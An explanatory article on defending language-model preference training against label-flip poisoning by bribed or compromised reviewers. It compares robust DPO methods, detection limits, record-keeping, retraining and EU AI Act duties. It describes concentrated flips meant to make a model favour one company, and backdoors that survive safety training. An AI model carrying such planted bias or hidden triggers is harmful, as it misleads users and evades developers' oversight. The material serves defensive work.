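Another approach doesn't look for individual bad labels at all. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. Let L(A) be the ordinary loss, the quantity that training minimises, for a label that prefers A, and L(B) the loss for one that prefers B. When the record says A, their method uses

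[(1 − ε) L(A) − ε L(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 10%, this comes to 1.125 L(A) − 0.125 L(B). Suppose ten reviewers think A is better, but one of the ten records is flipped. The nine correct labels contribute 10.125 L(A) − 1.125 L(B), and the flipped one contributes 1.125 L(B) − 0.125 L(A). The total is 10 L(A), the same as ten correct labels would give under the original loss L.

The correction makes the result right on average but noisier, so at a flip rate of ε the developer needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data for the same accuracy. That is about 1.6 times as much at a 10% flip rate and more than 6 times as much at 30%.

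Chowdhury and colleagues trained a small model to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the labels at random. On a scale where 1 is best, the corrected method scored 0.99, the same as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. They kept only comparisons with a reasonably clear winner, which made the task easier than most real reviewing.

### Flips concentrated on one subject

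A bribed reviewer chooses which labels to flip. Suppose 80% of honest judgments favour A on every subject, and an attacker corrupts 10% of all labels. The next table shows the share for A that a model would learn under each method, if it can fit each subject separately.

| Where the flips are | Recorded share for A | R3M, λ = 0.5 | Correction for a 10% flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, across all subjects | 74% | 82% | 80% |
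| All on one subject with a fifth of the comparisons, always from A to B | 30% | 21% | 25% |
| The other subjects in that case | 80% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

The correction recovers the honest 80% when the flips are random. When the flips are concentrated on one subject, both methods move that subject further from the truth and exaggerate the majority everywhere else. R3M reduces the influence of labels that conflict with the reward model's predictions, and on the attacked subject those are the honest labels. These results are calculated for an idealised setting. A real reward model also learns from honest labels on similar subjects, which could help if the attacked subject isn't too unusual.

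Simulations also suggest that flipped labels are harder to correct when the flips follow a pattern. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared several methods on data with known flips. The best method had an average error of 0.38 when the flips were random and 0.53 when they depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. With every label corrected, the error was about 0.16 in both cases.

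A developer can instead use each comparison's content to estimate the probability that its label was flipped, as *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes. This fits concentrated sabotage better than a single flip rate for all comparisons. But Luo and colleagues note that the method is reliable only if its model of the flips is correct. The attacker chooses the pattern of flips, so the model may be wrong.

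### A defence designed for attackers

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, published in October 2026, studies an attacker who can reverse any K labels in a fixed dataset. The developer has the attacked dataset and an upper limit on K, but no clean labels for comparison.

The main method, Trim-K, scores each comparison by how much reversing its label would change training. In the simple models the paper analyses, the score depends only on how different the two outputs are, so reversing the label doesn't change it. Trim-K removes the K comparisons with the highest scores and trains on the rest, without trying to identify which labels are false. A softer version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

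The paper proves a limit on how far the attack can move the trained model's parameters from those of a model trained on clean data:

distance ≤ (b + K × s / (N − K)) / μ

N is the number of comparisons, s is the highest score left after trimming, and b measures the harm from discarding honest comparisons. μ measures how strongly the remaining data constrains the parameters. If μ is small, the limit can be too loose to be useful. The proof also requires that the parameters stay within a fixed distance of their starting point and that K is at least the true number of flips.

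The main experiments used 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flipped the labels on 30% of them, which the paper calls a severe stress test. The table gives the average distance between each model's choices and those of a model trained on clean labels, where 0 means no difference. The "penalty" discourages moving away from the starting model.

| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-scoring comparisons | Targeted attack |
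|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Chowdhury and colleagues' correction | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Penalty only | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The correction for random flips worked best of these methods against random flips, but it was by far the worst against the targeted attack, where it did almost four times as badly as no defence. Trim-K did very well when the attacker flipped exactly the comparisons that it removes. Against the targeted attack, it removed only 42% of the flips, along with many honest labels, and did slightly worse than ordinary DPO. Adding the penalty helped much more than trimming did. However, the penalty moved the model 0.069 away from the clean one even with no flipped labels.

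At lower poisoning rates, that drawback can outweigh the penalty's benefit. When targeted attacks flipped 5% of the labels in further tests on three datasets, every method with the penalty produced a model further from the clean one than ordinary DPO did. Several laboratory attacks have changed a model's behaviour at that rate. On Anthropic's data, for example, the distance was 0.039 with the penalty and 0.015 with ordinary DPO, on a slightly different measure from the earlier tests. The methods with the penalty beat ordinary DPO on all three datasets only when the attacker flipped 20% or more of the labels.

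These distances are averages over many prompts, so a model that had learned to promote one company could look almost unchanged. The tests therefore provide little evidence about narrow sabotage.

The mathematical limit holds for any set of up to K flips, so it covers attackers who know about the defence, but the experiments don't include such an attacker. The targeted attack, from Yang and colleagues, is aimed at ordinary DPO and isn't designed to avoid the trimming. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, though preliminary tests on a very small one gave similar results.

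### Honest labels under suspicion

Some methods try to identify the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues proved how well this can work with one label per comparison. Even a developer who knew the true scores, and had no other reason to suspect or trust a label, would misjudge whether it was flipped with probability

1 / (1 + exp(score gap))

On a comparison that splits honest reviewers 55 to 45, the error rate is 45%, hardly better than guessing. It is 20% for an 80–20 split and about 5% for a three-point gap. Better software can't reduce the error below these rates, but collecting more labels for the same comparison can.

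Luo and colleagues' method gives each label a weight between 1 (trusted) and 0 (reversed), and lowers the weight when the model strongly contradicts the label. They tested it on a 1.5-billion-parameter language model after randomly flipping 10–30% of nearly 20,000 labels. The resulting model's answers won 53–55% of comparisons against those of a model trained with ordinary DPO on the original labels. A model trained with ordinary DPO on the partly flipped labels won only 35–46% against the same baseline.

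The method was much worse at finding the flips. It flagged about 30% of them, but also 11–13% of the unaltered labels. In a set of 10,000 labels with 1,000 flips, it would flag about 300 flips and at least 990 unaltered labels. A developer could reasonably train with such a method, but shouldn't use its flags to accuse reviewers.

A similar detector responds to disputed opinions as well as to sabotage. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is flipped. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its estimates scored 0.73 at separating deliberately flipped labels from unaltered ones. On a separate set of unaltered labels, they scored 0.78 at predicting which ones conflicted with an independent reward model. Some of those conflicting labels are probably mistakes, but others may be honest minority judgments, and the detector doesn't distinguish between the two.

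Discounting these labels also exaggerates narrow majorities. If honest reviewers split 55 to 45, R3M with λ = 0.5 would fit a split of about 59 to 41. With β = 0.1, the trained model would write the more popular answer about 40 times as often as the other, compared with 7.4 times under ordinary training. Sending suspect comparisons to more reviewers is safer than discounting them automatically.

The dataset affects how much protection a developer needs. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) shows that ordinary training can tolerate random errors up to a threshold when good and bad outputs are clearly different. It recommends checking this before choosing a training method.

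### Records for every label

Once an investigation identifies a corrupt reviewer, the developer needs to know which labels that person supplied and where those labels were used. It can find out only if it recorded the following information from the start.

| Record | What it allows the developer to do |
|---|---|
| A code for the account, with the time and login session | Find all of a reviewer's labels, or only those made after a theft or sale |
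| The prompt, both outputs and their order on the screen | Have somebody else judge the same comparison |
| The version of the guidelines | Separate a reviewer's dishonesty from a bad instruction |
| The original label and every later change, with the name of whoever made it | Detect an insider who edits labels after submission |
| Every dataset and training run that used the label | Find the affected reward models and chatbots |

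The records need little storage, since even at ten kilobytes each, 100,000 of them fit in one gigabyte. Linking records between companies is harder, because the vendor may know who owns an account while only the developer knows which models used its labels. Contracts should require both companies to keep the same code for each account. Using a code instead of a name also means the developer's engineers don't need to know who the reviewer is.

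### Withdrawing a reviewer's labels

The developer should set the labels aside rather than erase them. They are evidence, and the developer may need to restore them if the accusation proves wrong.

In the earlier example, a reviewer with 1,000 labels reversed 20 judgments about one company. About five of those reversals would match a colleague's answer and look normal, so it is safer to withdraw all 1,000 labels than only those that look false. If the account was stolen or sold, the developer can keep the labels from before it changed hands.

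Replacing 1,000 of a corrupt reviewer's labels at $8 each costs $8,000. If three people judged each comparison, the two remaining reviewers will agree about 75% of the time, so only about 250 comparisons need a new judgment, which costs $2,000. The vendor should also recalculate the other reviewers' accuracy scores, since the corrupt labels may have lowered the scores of honest people. If the corrupt reviewer also checked other people's work, the developer has to re-examine the labels that person approved or rejected.

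### Why deleting labels doesn't repair the model

During training, each label slightly changes the model's parameters. Deleting the label from the dataset afterwards doesn't reverse that change.

The developer also can't simply subtract the change a flipped label caused. The fixed change per flip that Yang and colleagues found holds only in simple models. In a neural network, the change depends on the parameters when the model trains on that label, and earlier labels shaped those parameters. The flip then influences every later training step, including those based on honest labels.

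Corrupted labels can also affect more than one model. Developers may have used a corrupted reward model to train several chatbots, select gold questions or filter other data. If one of those chatbots wrote the outputs for the next round of comparisons, those outputs may share its bias. The records therefore have to cover training runs as well as labels.

### Retraining or going back

If the labels were used only to train a reward model, the developer can train a new one without them. Comparing the two models on the affected subject shows how much the labels mattered. Training results vary by chance, so the developer should train each version several times before drawing conclusions from a small difference.

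Repairing a chatbot takes more work once it has learned from the corrupted labels. The most reliable way is to return to a copy saved before it was trained on those labels and repeat the later steps without them. The amount of work depends on how the developer organised the training. If the developer added labels in ten weekly batches and the corrupt reviewer started in week seven, it can return to the copy from week six and repeat four batches. If it mixed all the labels together in a single run, it has to repeat the whole run.

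During retraining, the developer can redeploy an earlier model. Users then lose the newer model's improvements, possibly including security fixes, so this makes most sense when the sabotage could cause serious harm.

Further training on corrected labels is cheaper and may be enough to remove a visible bias, such as a preference for one company, but it is much less reliable against a backdoor. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and other organisations found that backdoors they had planted in language models survived standard safety training. If the developer doesn't know the trigger phrase, the new training may not affect the backdoor.

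### Testing the affected subject

After the repair, the developer should write prompts about the company or topic in question and closely related ones, and give them to the suspect model, the repaired model and a copy from before the corruption. If the repaired model still favours the company more than the old copy does, some of the effect may remain, or the data may still contain labels from other corrupt reviewers.

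Such tests need many answers when the behaviour is rare. If none of 300 answers shows it, the developer can be 95% confident only that it occurs in less than about 1% of similar answers. With 3,000 answers, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

These figures don't apply to a backdoor unless the test prompts contain the trigger. The developer can again use the records to look for it. If the corrupt reviewer wrote prompts, the developer can search them for unusual repeated phrases and test each one. If the reviewer only compared outputs, the developer can look for features that the chosen outputs had in common.

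### The EU's rules on data poisoning

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate cybersecurity, including measures against data poisoning. The measures should suit the risks, and the article does not prescribe particular checks on reviewers.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, amended the act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and migration now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028.

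A general chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, but it can become part of one if a company builds it into software that ranks job applicants. That company would then need assurances about labels it never collected, which gives the model's developer a commercial reason to keep good records. Article 55 of the act sets separate cybersecurity rules for some general-purpose models, and *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines them alongside Article 15.
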